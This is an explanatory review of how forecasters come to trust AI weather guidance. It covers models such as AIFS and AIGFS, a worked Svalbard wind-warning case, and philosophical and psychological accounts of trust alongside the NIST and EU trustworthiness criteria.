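# Trustworthiness of AI guidance in high-stakes forecasting: definitions and measurement

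## How AI guidance becomes a weather warning

National weather services warn the public of hail, damaging wind, floods, heat and other hazards. A forecaster decides whether to issue a warning after consulting guidance, which means any model output or other tool that helps in judging what the weather will do. Some of that guidance has come from artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. In *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues list earlier AI forecasts of tornadoes, hail, damaging wind and hurricane intensity. AI models that forecast global weather are newer, and large weather centres in Europe and the United States began running them as part of their daily service in 2025.

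Whether AI guidance deserves trust and whether its users trust it can have different answers, since a forecaster may rely on a poor tool or ignore a good one. Bostrom and colleagues found that discussion at a 2022 workshop of 30 social, psychological, geophysical and computational scientists kept returning to two closely related questions: how people come to judge a system trustworthy, and how developers can build systems that are more worthy of trust. Participants tended to take up one or the other, but Bostrom and colleagues see value in asking them together.

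### From observations to a household

On 6 March 2026 the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, MET Norway, issued a yellow warning for strong wind gusts over Nordenskiöld Land, the most populated part of the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Lillegraven, Noer and Østvand (2026) later reviewed the case in *Verification of Operational Weather Prediction Models*. The forecasters had compared physics-based models, which compute future weather from the equations of the atmosphere. AI guidance enters the warning process at the same point, and the later steps are the same.

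The chain starts with observations from weather stations, ships, balloons, aircraft, satellites and radars. Modellers have to trust these instruments, which have faults. In strong wind, for example, gauges catch too little snow. Lillegraven and colleagues suspect that their models are too dry along the coast and in the fjords, and that the snow missing from the gauges makes the models look more accurate than they are.

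The guidance comes next, and that day the models disagreed. AROME-Arctic, a regional model with grid points 2.5 km apart, gave a maximum wind of 55 knots at Longyearbyen airport. The IFS, the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gave 20 knots. The IFS supplied no gust forecast, so AROME-Arctic was the main source for gusts. Its forecast for 54 hours ahead showed gusts above 45 metres per second in some places and between 30 and 40 in the rest of the area. The threshold for a yellow warning there is a gust speed of 35 metres per second.

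At this point a forecaster trusts a model's record for a particular quantity in a particular place. Over the whole spring, the two models did about equally well on wind at the Svalbard stations, but AROME-Arctic tended to forecast too much wind and the IFS too little. The airport recorded 30 knots. A station 450 metres up on Platåberget did record a gust of 36.6 metres per second, but Longyearbyen itself had 26.2 and other stations had 20 to 23. The warning still led to higher avalanche danger levels, which Lillegraven and colleagues call "likely a prudent measure", and to flight cancellations, which they think were unnecessary in hindsight.

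Whoever cancelled the flights was trusting the forecasting office and its colour code. A yellow warning does not show that two models differed by 35 knots. Emergency managers, the local officials who prepare crews and shelters, are in a similar position, though they now receive some numbers too. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent body of the National Weather Service, considers it very useful for broadcasters and emergency services to know how likely a flash flood or large hail is in their area. Households are furthest from the models. They usually get a message on a phone or from a broadcaster, and have little to judge it by except who sent it and how earlier warnings turned out. The forecaster is the person in the chain who weighs the guidance itself, so trust in AI guidance primarily concerns forecasters.

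### How a physics-based model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores a few quantities for each cell. In ICON, the German weather service's model, these are wind, pressure, density and the various forms of water (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*). The model needs a starting state, which observations alone cannot supply because they leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. Meteorologists therefore take a short forecast from the previous run and correct it towards the new observations, which they call data assimilation. The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

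From there the computer solves the equations of motion for one short time step, uses the result as the new starting point, and repeats until it reaches the end of the forecast. Some processes, such as turbulence and the growth of cloud droplets, are too small for the grid to resolve. On a coarse grid, whole thunderstorms are too small as well. The model uses approximate formulas for the combined effect of these processes on each cell, and these formulas can introduce much of the error in a forecast of heavy rain or hail.

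Grid spacing matters a great deal for warnings. The IFS uses a grid spacing of about 9 km. The Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a physics-based model that the National Weather Service put into operation on 3 November 2026, makes a new forecast every hour on a 3 km grid. NOAA says this is enough detail to predict thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods.

### Three kinds of AI guidance

Tools called AI do quite different jobs. *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which National Weather Service forecasters were shown two prototypes, each with a narrow job. Both forecast up to 36 hours ahead. At that range there is no storm on the radar yet, so the tools interpret storms simulated by a physics-based model. If that model puts no storm over a county, neither tool can do much to correct it.

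The first gives the probability of severe hail, which in the United States means stones at least 2.54 cm (one inch) across. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the input data, such as whether the rising air in a storm exceeds a certain speed, with a prediction at the end of each path. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and, for each test, chooses among only a random subset of the inputs. The trees therefore make different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of those errors. If 60 trees in a forest of 200 predict severe hail, the raw probability is 30 per cent.

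The other tool classifies simulated storms by giving the probability that each is a supercell (a long-lived storm with a rotating updraught, the type most associated with very large hail), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. It is a convolutional neural network, a design also used for image recognition. Small numerical filters pass across the gridded data, and training adjusts them until their combined output separates the classes in the training examples. The developers had also applied the network to a different physics-based model from the one they trained it on, so a forecaster has reason to ask whether it is still skilful with the new model.

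A global AI weather model is far more ambitious, because it does the work of the physics-based model itself. ECMWF's version is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS, and Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, set out how the single-forecast version works. If $x_t$ stands for the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, the model computes

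$$x_{t+6h} = F_\theta(x_{t-6h},\, x_t)$$

where $F_\theta$ is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Two states six hours apart go in and the state six hours later comes out. That output then becomes an input for the next step. A 10-day forecast takes 40 steps, and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

AIFS was trained in two stages. The first used single six-hour forecasts and data from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2022. In the second, the network used its own output as input to make progressively longer forecasts, up to 72 hours, which were compared with ECMWF's daily analyses from 2016 to 2022. AIFS still depends on physics-based modelling. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model corrected by observations, and each live AIFS forecast starts from an analysis that the physics-based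 IFS helped to make.

Nothing in $F_\theta$ guarantees that its output is physically possible, however. The pre-operational version of AIFS sometimes produced negative rainfall. It also produced more convective rain (the part from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this in the last layer of the network. The function $\max(0, x)$ removes negative rain, and the network now expresses convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1. This also largely corrected an excess of very light rain. The earlier version also forecast falls of more than 10 mm too rarely, which matters more for flood warnings.

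Many AI weather models understate local heavy rain partly because of how they are trained. Training penalizes the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Suppose that 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal odds for each. A forecast that puts all 20 mm on one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 mm in both towns and the squared errors add up to 800, so its average penalty is 400. A forecast of 10 mm for each town is always wrong by 10 mm in both, so its penalty is always 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, although 10 mm in both towns will not happen. A forecaster who warns at 15 mm would see no reason in that forecast to warn either town.

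Meteorologists call the effect blurring or smoothing. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe it as typical of the first generation of AI models. The UK Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* says it affects features such as cold fronts and tightly wound storm centres. One remedy is to change the penalty used in training. In July 2026 the US National Weather Service stopped scoring its global AI model, the AIGFS, by squared error at each grid point and adopted a measure based on spherical harmonics, which split a global field into waves of different sizes. Its *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) attributes less blurring and better forecasts of rainfall and hurricane intensity to this and two other changes to the training. The Met Office reports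 sharper storms from a similar change to one of its own models.

### Ensembles

No analysis is exact, and its small errors grow as the forecast runs. Weather centres therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. If 12 of 31 members give gusts above the warning threshold, the simplest reading is a probability of 12/31, or 39 per cent. How far to trust that probability depends on how often the event has followed such forecasts in the past.

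An ensemble works much better for the two towns than a single averaged forecast. If each member keeps its rain concentrated, about half the members forecast 20 mm for one town and half for the other, so the forecaster can see an even chance of heavy rain in each. This holds only if each member is realistic on its own, and the Met Office cautions that producing many forecasts does not guarantee that.

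A second source of uncertainty is the model itself. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains how NOAA's AI ensemble, the AIGEFS, accounts for both sources. It uses the same altered starting states as NOAA's physics-based ensemble, the GEFS, and gives its members different sets of weights from the training process. This 31-member ensemble performs about as well as the GEFS. NOAA also combines the two into a 62-member hybrid, which outperforms both on all the major atmospheric fields, presumably because physics-based and AI models tend to err in different ways. For hurricanes, the hybrid improved track forecasts but predicted intensity less accurately than the GEFS alone, so a forecaster could reasonably trust it on a storm's path but not on its wind strength.

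### AI models in operation in late 2026

ECMWF, NOAA and the German weather service all run global AI models as part of their regular service. ECMWF has run the single-forecast AIFS operationally since 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026 and brought the centre's first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover. On the same day, ECMWF upgraded the physics-based IFS and stopped running outside developers' AI models in real time (ECMWF, 2026).

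NOAA lists three operational systems: the AIGFS (which makes a single forecast), the AIGEFS and the hybrid. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) carries NOAA's December 2025 launch announcement. NOAA built the AIGFS by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast model on NOAA and European data. Its low computing demand is a large part of the appeal. According to Wang and colleagues, a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physics-based equivalent, although that model also works on a finer grid. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) introduced public pages that have shown, since June 2026, how the three systems score against observations.

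Göcke and colleagues report that AICON has been in full operational use in Germany since 2 March 2026. Other services are more cautious or less far along. The Met Office described its model FastNet in 2026 as "not yet operational", and in *Bris*, Ingstad, Haugen and colleagues present MET Norway's 16-member AI ensemble as pre-operational. ECMWF, NOAA and the German service run AI models beside physics-based ones, so forecasters can compare the new guidance with the guidance they already had.

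### Why the stakes matter for trust

Forecasters on a severe-weather shift do not always welcome more guidance. They told Cains and colleagues that they already have more information than they can look at, and that in fast-moving events they have no time to study how each tool works. Trust therefore determines which tools they open at all.

False alarms and misses also do unequal harm, and to different people. On Svalbard, passengers lost their flights because of a false alarm, while a miss could have left people travelling under avalanche slopes with the danger level set too low. This helps explain why Lillegraven and colleagues judged the same forecast good enough for raising the avalanche level but, at least in hindsight, not for stopping the planes. It is hard to say whether a forecast deserves trust without specifying the decision it will be used for.

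Evidence is scarcest for the days that matter most. The Met Office points out that extremes are rare in the data used to train AI models. Forecasters also see few extremes, and a tool's record on a hundred ordinary days may reveal little about how it will perform on the worst day of the decade. Frequent upgrades give them even less time to judge each version. The regional model that MET Norway shares with its neighbours has stayed on the same main version since March 2021, long enough for forecasters to learn how it behaves. AIFS went from version 1.0 to 1.1 to 2 in under fifteen months, and a forecaster could easily have used version 1.0 every day without seeing how it performed in a record storm.

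## What trust and trustworthiness mean, and whether a machine can have either

A forecaster who says she trusts a model could mean that she follows it (reliance), expects its next forecast to be right (confidence), is willing to depend on it (trust), or thinks it deserves all of these (trustworthiness). A researcher who measures one of these has not measured the others. Philosophers and psychologists use these four terms to separate the meanings, although they do not all define them the same way.

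### One hail forecast, four concepts

Suppose a National Weather Service forecaster in Kansas uses physics-based models to estimate a 15 per cent chance of severe hail in one county tomorrow. She then checks a random forest that predicts hail, which gives 30 per cent, and raises her own estimate to 30. Raising her estimate is an act of reliance, and a colleague could find it in the office's records.

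The change may come from trust, which is her willingness to depend on the tool although she cannot know tonight whether it is right. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An office rule might oblige her to start from the tool's figure whether or not she trusts it. Singh and Mayer point out in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* that people also rely on a technology because they have no workable alternative. She might also trust the tool but not use it because its output arrives after her deadline.

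Confidence is an expectation about the future based on past events. Bostrom and colleagues note that a forecaster can trust a type of AI guidance because it is often skilful in one weather situation, yet have low confidence in a particular prediction in another. The Kansas forecaster may have seen the tool do well with isolated supercells all spring but doubt its 30 per cent forecast for tomorrow because she expects a long line of storms.

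The forecaster's beliefs about the tool don't determine whether it is trustworthy. If engineers last week replaced the physics-based model that feeds it, and its probabilities are now far too high, it no longer deserves her trust, but she may not notice for months. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) illustrate this gap between trust and trustworthiness with Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, because they didn't know she was unqualified. People make the opposite error when they disbelieve a competent person out of prejudice. A forecaster who discounts a good tool merely because it is labeled "AI" makes a similar mistake.

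### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers who write about trust think it is reliance plus something more. They disagree about what more is needed, and whether a machine can be trusted in this sense depends on the answer. They also developed their theories mainly to explain trust between people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably the dominant paradigm.

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), proposed that trust differs from mere reliance in that it depends on the other person's good will. Suppose someone poisons food on the local shop's shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Baier argues that these customers still rely on others but no longer trust them. They trust the shopkeeper only if they count on his wanting them to come to no harm, and not just on his concern for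 his profits.

Baier's test is how people feel when someone they depended on fails them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed with him, "but not let down by him", and certainly not betrayed. Kant was a person, so the difference depends on how the neighbours relied on him. They were counting on his habits, and he owed them nothing. A forecaster misled by a hail tool seems to be in the same position. She can be disappointed, and annoyed with herself, but resentment towards the tool, a random forest, would be out of place.

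Baier first defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of good will. She adds that we trust someone *with* something we value and leave them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps that discretion, even if he means well. Weather warnings fit this pattern well, because a household trusts the forecaster with its safety and leaves her to judge how high a chance of hail justifies a warning. The pattern poorly describes the forecaster's own relation to her random-forest tool, because the tool has no will and she is vulnerable only to its errors.

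The philosopher Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment rather than good will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives her example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to count on the leftovers, but has no ground for feeling betrayed if one day there are none, since nobody had promised any food. According to Lewendon-Evans's review of Hawley's 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, commitment also explains distrust and betrayal. For Hawley, trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled. They are careful about what they take on and diligent in doing it, whatever their motives.

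Dropping motives makes the idea easier to apply to machines. A hail tool's documentation might state what the tool forecasts and how far ahead, and one could treat that as a commitment, but it seems to belong to the person who wrote the documentation rather than to the tool. Hawley's view is also awkward for tools because one way to never break a commitment is to make very few. A hail tool that gave no figure on any difficult day would keep all its commitments but be useless to a forecaster.

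The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues, in Severin de Wit's summary in *Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, that people should worry less about whether the public trusts institutions and more about whether the institutions deserve it. The goal is well-placed trust, given to those who deserve it and withheld from those who do not. Researchers on automation have a related idea, calibrated trust. If a weather service tried to raise its forecasters' trust in AI guidance, it would help them only if the guidance were good. If the guidance were poor, the harm would grow as their trust in it increased.

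### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Psychologists and management researchers mostly use a model from workplace research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They distinguish this willingness from actually taking the risk, which corresponds to reliance as described above.

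They name three qualities that people look for when deciding whether to trust someone. Ability is skill within a domain, and it doesn't always carry over to others: a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. NOAA's hybrid ensemble is similarly uneven, with better hurricane tracks but worse hurricane intensities. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. An employee might still hesitate to admit a mistake to a manager of great ability and integrity because, without any particular attachment to him, she may use the information for the company's good at his expense. People also differ in how readily they trust others before they have any information about them, which could be one reason why two forecasters react differently to the same new tool on the first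 day.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people for bringing him bad news, they can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any. Predictability is much more useful in an instrument, because a consistent error is easier to correct for than a vindictive boss. If a model always forecasts gusts 5 metres per second too strong, a forecaster can subtract 5 and use the result. This difference is one reason to doubt that a theory of trust between colleagues applies unchanged to guidance.

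Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. On a strict reading, this excludes the random forest, but the definition depends on what the truster perceives. Bostrom and colleagues describe experiments, begun at Stanford University, in which people treated computers in many of the ways they treat other people. Other studies found that a humanlike appearance may slow the loss of trust when a system starts to perform worse. It is still unclear whether professionals such as weather forecasters respond this way. If they do, a forecaster could trust a hail tool in the full sense of the 1995 definition, although the tool has no volition. Psychologists could then measure her trust, but the measurement could not show that her trust makes sense.

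### The charge of a category mistake

In 2019 a group of 52 experts convened by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Within days one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the idea as "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that good, robust AI would let an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically to greater effect. In his view, talk of trustworthy AI served to make an investment strategy look good.

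Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. In the affective account, the trusted party is moved by the trust placed in them and cares about the person who gave it. In the normative account, the trusted party ought to do what they are trusted to do and can be blamed for failing. In the rational account, the truster only has to work out how likely the other party is to perform. AI cannot satisfy the first two accounts because it has no emotions and cannot answer for its actions. It does satisfy the third, but Ryan maintains that calculating likely performance is a form of reliance, not trust.

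Defenders of trustworthy AI must therefore either keep a concept of trust that excludes machines or weaken it until it includes them but no longer counts as trust. Joshua Hatherley, whom Durán and Pozzi group with Ryan, holds that we rely on people when we predict that they will do something, and trust them when we judge that they ought to. If this is right, a hail tool with a dreadful record is not untrustworthy either, because the word does not apply to machines.

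*In AI We Trust* warns that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi report a similar fear from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who expects companies to evade liability by blaming the characteristics of their software. A weather service would be doing this if it explained a missed hailstorm by saying that its AI had let the public down. In medicine, Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that talk of trusting AI will make patients undervalue doctors, who may sometimes be less accurate but owe their patients more than accuracy.

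Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Ryan does not object to forecasters relying on a good hail tool, and most of Ryan's opponents accept that current AI has no feelings about the matter. The argument also depends on its first premise, that trust requires a will or a capacity to take blame, which someone who uses the word more broadly can consistently reject. The remaining, substantive question is whether a forecaster needs anything from a tool beyond good performance and, if so, who can supply it.

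### Replies that keep the word

Some philosophers argue that AI has a weak form of agency. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument for this by Georg Starke and colleagues, based on the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key's shape helps ensure that people lock up, so the key plays a part in a human arrangement and counts, in a weak sense, as an agent. On this view, an AI system can also be an agent, and people can infer its "intentions" from what it tends to bring about. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough to make a system responsible for anything. A rain gauge would also have this kind of agency, yet people can decide whether to use one without a theory of trust.

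Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust without relying on agency. In their view, trust begins when a person stops checking. For example, the Kansas forecaster might compare the hail tool with the physics-based storm forecasts every day in April, then be satisfied by June and use the tool's figure without checking it. She would then have what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust. If she also considered the tool trustworthy, she would have the fuller kind, which they call paradigmatic trust. This definition appeals to researchers because they can observe whether a forecaster opens the other charts. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why giving up the checks should turn reliance into trust. Another difficulty is that a forecaster on a busy shift may stop checking because she has run out of time, even if she has no particular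 faith in the tool.

Philip Nickel's account of trust focuses on discretion, which also had a place in Baier's account. In his view, a doctor who lets an AI application answer a question she used to answer herself gives it some of her authority and expects it to work as it should. Its designers are obliged to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi ask whether the doctor then trusts the application itself or only the people who made it, which Nickel leaves open.

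A bolder reply to the charge of a category mistake is that trust in AI need not be the same concept as trust in people, so it need not assume that the machine has motives. Both kinds of trust may require good performance and some further assurance, which matters because the truster is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. Between people, that assurance comes from good will or moral obligation. For AI, it would come from such things as fairness, openness about how the system works, and human oversight. The usual example is software for detecting skin cancer, which has matched specialists in tests, although some programs do significantly worse on dark skin.

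That example is only weak support for a richer notion of trust, because doing worse on dark skin is a failure of performance that a test with enough dark-skinned patients would have found. A hail tool could have the same fault. If its training data came mostly from towns, where more people are around to report hail, it could give probabilities that are too low for open ranchland, and checking its record county by county would show this. Human oversight is a stronger example, because no accuracy score can show whether someone is in a position to overrule the tool.

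One clear merit of starting from vulnerability is that it directs attention to the people who stand to lose most. If the hail tool fails, a family camping in the county tomorrow could be badly hurt, while the forecaster would only have a bad day at work. The family has never heard of the tool and cannot decide whether to rely on it. Judging the tool only by what forecasters want from it would leave that family out.

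### What a hail model owes its users

Another answer to the charge of a category mistake starts from function. A heart that beats too slowly is malfunctioning, even though it has no motives. Washing machines and AI models are also supposed to work in certain ways. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy for a task to the degree that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function.

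Functions can come from a designer's intentions or from a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives cut things and people benefited. Where the two sources conflict, history takes precedence, which is how the account handles bad design. A diagnostic program whose design omits the most common tumours does everything its designer intended, but it still fails as a diagnostic program because such programs exist to find tumours.

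The random forest was designed to give the probability of severe hail. Hail guidance in general has presumably survived in forecast offices because it helped forecasters recognize dangerous days in time. The tool should therefore give higher probabilities on days with severe hail than on other days, and when it gives a probability of 30 per cent, severe hail should occur about three times in ten.

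The tool's disposition can be judged only over many forecasts. If it gives a 10 per cent chance of hail and hail falls, it may have done exactly what it should, since hail ought to follow one in ten such forecasts. The tool would fail if hail followed its 30 per cent forecasts only one time in ten, or if it kept giving low figures for ranchland where hail is common. The ranchland case rightly counts as a failure on this account, even though the tool might be working as its designers intended.

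Record storms are harder for the account to handle. A thing functions properly if it works in a way that succeeds in *normal* conditions, and a hailstorm unlike any in the training data is not normal. A tool that missed the storm would therefore seem to have breached no obligation, even though the forecaster needed it most that day. The account partly avoids this problem because its standard varies with the interests of whoever is asking. For someone who issues warnings, forecasting extreme days is one of the tasks that count. The same tool could then be trustworthy for deciding how many staff to call in and untrustworthy for deciding whether to warn. The Svalbard wind forecast was similarly adequate for raising the avalanche level but not for cancelling flights.

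New AI models raise a further problem because it is unclear which history counts as theirs. AIFS belongs to a long line of weather models and also to a very short line of neural networks that forecast global weather, and the account does not settle which line gives it its obligations. Accuracy is also not the only thing that keeps a model in service, since the AIGFS also appeals to NOAA because it needs little computing power. If whatever explains a model's survival becomes part of its function, then using little computing power is one of its obligations, even though that alone does not help people who rely on the forecast. A defender could reply that an efficient forecast benefits people only if it is also a good one. That seems correct, but it means that history alone does not determine the function.

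The account does explain why the demands on AI vary from one use to the next. A program that scores credit applications should give its reasons, because applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a hail tool needs to explain its output only as far as the explanation helps the forecaster predict hail.

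Ryan could accept almost all of this without changing position, because a malfunctioning heart wrongs no one, and neither does a malfunctioning hail tool. The function-based account gives "trustworthy for this task" a usable meaning, and that is the meaning a forecaster mostly needs. But it does not make the tool capable of betraying her, so the part of trust that interested Baier still applies only to people.

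### Shared values and past performance

Researchers who study how the public responds to hazards reached a similar division by asking why people accept or reject what a regulator or a company tells them about a risk. Bostrom and colleagues describe three of these researchers' models.

In their model of trust, confidence and cooperation, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish two grounds for cooperating with someone. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to others because one judges that they share one's intentions or values. Confidence is the belief, from experience or evidence, that events will turn out as expected. People who do not know an organization must rely mostly on its apparent values, whereas people who know it can look at its record. Trust also influences confidence, because it affects how people judge past performance. Two farmers who have received identical hail warnings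 for ten years may remember different numbers of false alarms if only one thinks the weather service cares about farmers.

On this model, most of what forecasters call trust in guidance is confidence. A forecaster who trusts a tool in general but doubts today's output bases both judgements on performance, the first across many days and the second for a single situation. Neither judgement depends on shared values. Siegrist concluded more generally in 2021 that "trust is not an appropriate term to describe the reliance on modern technology". He agrees with Ryan about the word, but his reasons come from psychology rather than moral philosophy.

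The evidence for a sharp line between trust and confidence is weaker than the definitions suggest. In surveys, people's answers about the two are closely correlated, and Bostrom and colleagues note that this has led researchers to ask whether anyone can separate them in practice. Siegrist himself says a lack of causal research holds the subject back. To test the distinction, an experiment would have to change a tool's track record while keeping its makers' apparent values the same, and then do the reverse.

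The intuitive detection theory model describes how people judge the trustworthiness of risk managers, whose job is to decide when a danger calls for action. It borrows from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell a signal from noise and their readiness to report one. Mathew White and colleagues tested the model and found that three judgements predict how trustworthy people think a risk manager is: competence in telling danger from safety, care (a readiness to act when danger is uncertain), and openness and honesty.

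Two weather offices that use the same hail forecasting tool can show the difference between competence and care. The tool gives both a 30 per cent chance of severe hail. One office issues a warning whenever the chance reaches 20 per cent, and the other waits for 50. They are equally good at telling dangerous days from safe ones, since they use the same figures, but the office with the lower threshold will miss fewer hailstorms and raise more false alarms. People who mind a missed hailstorm more than a false alarm may well see that office as the more caring of the two. That care comes from the people who set the threshold, even though the tool supplies much of the competence.

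Developers also make some of these choices, but less visibly. For example, the squared-error penalty blurs local heavy rain, so whoever chose it has in effect made the guidance slower to signal danger, even though the network itself has no attitude toward misses and false alarms.

Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon's associationist model is the least favourable to people's judgement, because it treats trust as a result of a general liking or dislike for a technology. Their evidence comes from subjects such as genetically modified food. If the model holds for forecasters, one who disliked AI on principle would trust the hail tool less whatever its record, and better scores would do little to change her mind.

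Nobody can justify confidence in a neural network by reading through its calculations. Durán and Pozzi defend computational reliabilism, a theory Durán helped to develop, as a serious rival to demands for transparency. It accepts that the system is a black box and bases confidence on three other kinds of evidence: how the system performs in technical tests, how far it draws on established science, and whether the relevant experts have debated and accepted its results. AI weather models can have all three. Durán and Pozzi concede that a system could satisfy the theory by being right more often than not and still make a rare mistake with terrible consequences. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available carry too much weight. Severe hail is rare in any one county, so a model's good overall record could easily carry too much weight and hide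 failures in forecasting hail.

### Whose benevolence, whose integrity?

If a tool can have ability but not benevolence or integrity, it makes sense to look for those two qualities in the people responsible for it. According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Singh and Mayer reach a similar position from the ability, benevolence and integrity model, which Mayer helped develop. They argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness apart from the organization that uses it, so they apply the three qualities to the technology and the organization together. They add that describing the software as if it had a mind of its own hides what people and organizations contribute.

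For hail guidance, ability would cover the radar data, the training cases and the algorithm. Few citizens have a personal relationship with a government agency, so benevolence would mean that the weather service looks after the interests of a given resident and others like her. Singh and Mayer take this reading from a study of trust in the US federal government. Integrity would mean that the service keeps to principles the resident accepts, for example by publishing its false alarms along with its successes.

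Benevolence and integrity do not always go together. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI favours married couples for mortgages. A married couple who disapproved of this would find the bank benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. If a weather service tuned its hail guidance to do best over cities, where hail damages the most property, a city resident who thought this unfair would judge the service the same way, while a rancher would find it lacking in both.

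This solution works only if people can trust organizations, and not merely rely on them. Hawley doubted that they can, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups, as *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) explains. Durán and Pozzi expect little difficulty in extending trust from individuals to institutions, and give the World Health Organization as an example. A weather service fits their view fairly well, even by Hawley's own standard of commitment. United States federal policy specifies when forecasters must issue many of their products, so the public can hold the service to specific rules. Unlike Kant's neighbours, residents who received no warning because an office had ignored its own rules would have a grievance.

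It can be hard to say which organization is responsible for what in an AI model. For robots and vehicles, Singh and Mayer suggest distinguishing the builder, the owner, the operator and the maintainer. The AIGFS needs a similar division because NOAA runs it but built it on Google DeepMind's GraphCast. A NOAA forecaster who uses it depends on the care and honesty of at least two organizations, her employer and Google DeepMind.

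Durán and Pozzi also object to tracing everything back to people because developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns and adapts will do. This objection applies less to the global models now in operation than to some other AI, because their weights stay fixed between upgrades. Their unexpected errors come from unfamiliar weather. Developers cannot predict each error in an unprecedented storm, but they can test the model on the worst storms on record before releasing it and tell forecasters how it performed.

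## Two definitions in use: published standards and users' judgements

A weather service can judge whether a hail tool is trustworthy by checking it against a published list of criteria or by asking the forecasters who use it. Researchers use the word "trustworthiness" for what either method measures, though the results may differ. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI and ethics, describes the concept as "a contested terrain" where technical, psychological, ethical and social ideas sometimes conflict. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines it in a single table both as a property that leads people to trust an AI and as a property that justifies trusting it.

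### The American and European criteria

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Its section *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The expert group that Metzinger criticized had already drawn up seven requirements for Europe. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) presents them along with three general conditions: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

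The two lists overlap a good deal. The last column of the table gives possible ways for a weather service to check each criterion for a hail tool.

| US characteristic | Nearest European requirement | Possible check for a hail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Compare its forecasts with observed hail |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Confirm that forecasters have other guidance if it fails |
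| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Run it with missing or corrupted input data |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency; accountability | Read the documentation and see who answers for errors |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Ask forecasters to predict what it will do |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Little to check on privacy; check the quality of the data |
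| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Compare its performance across counties |
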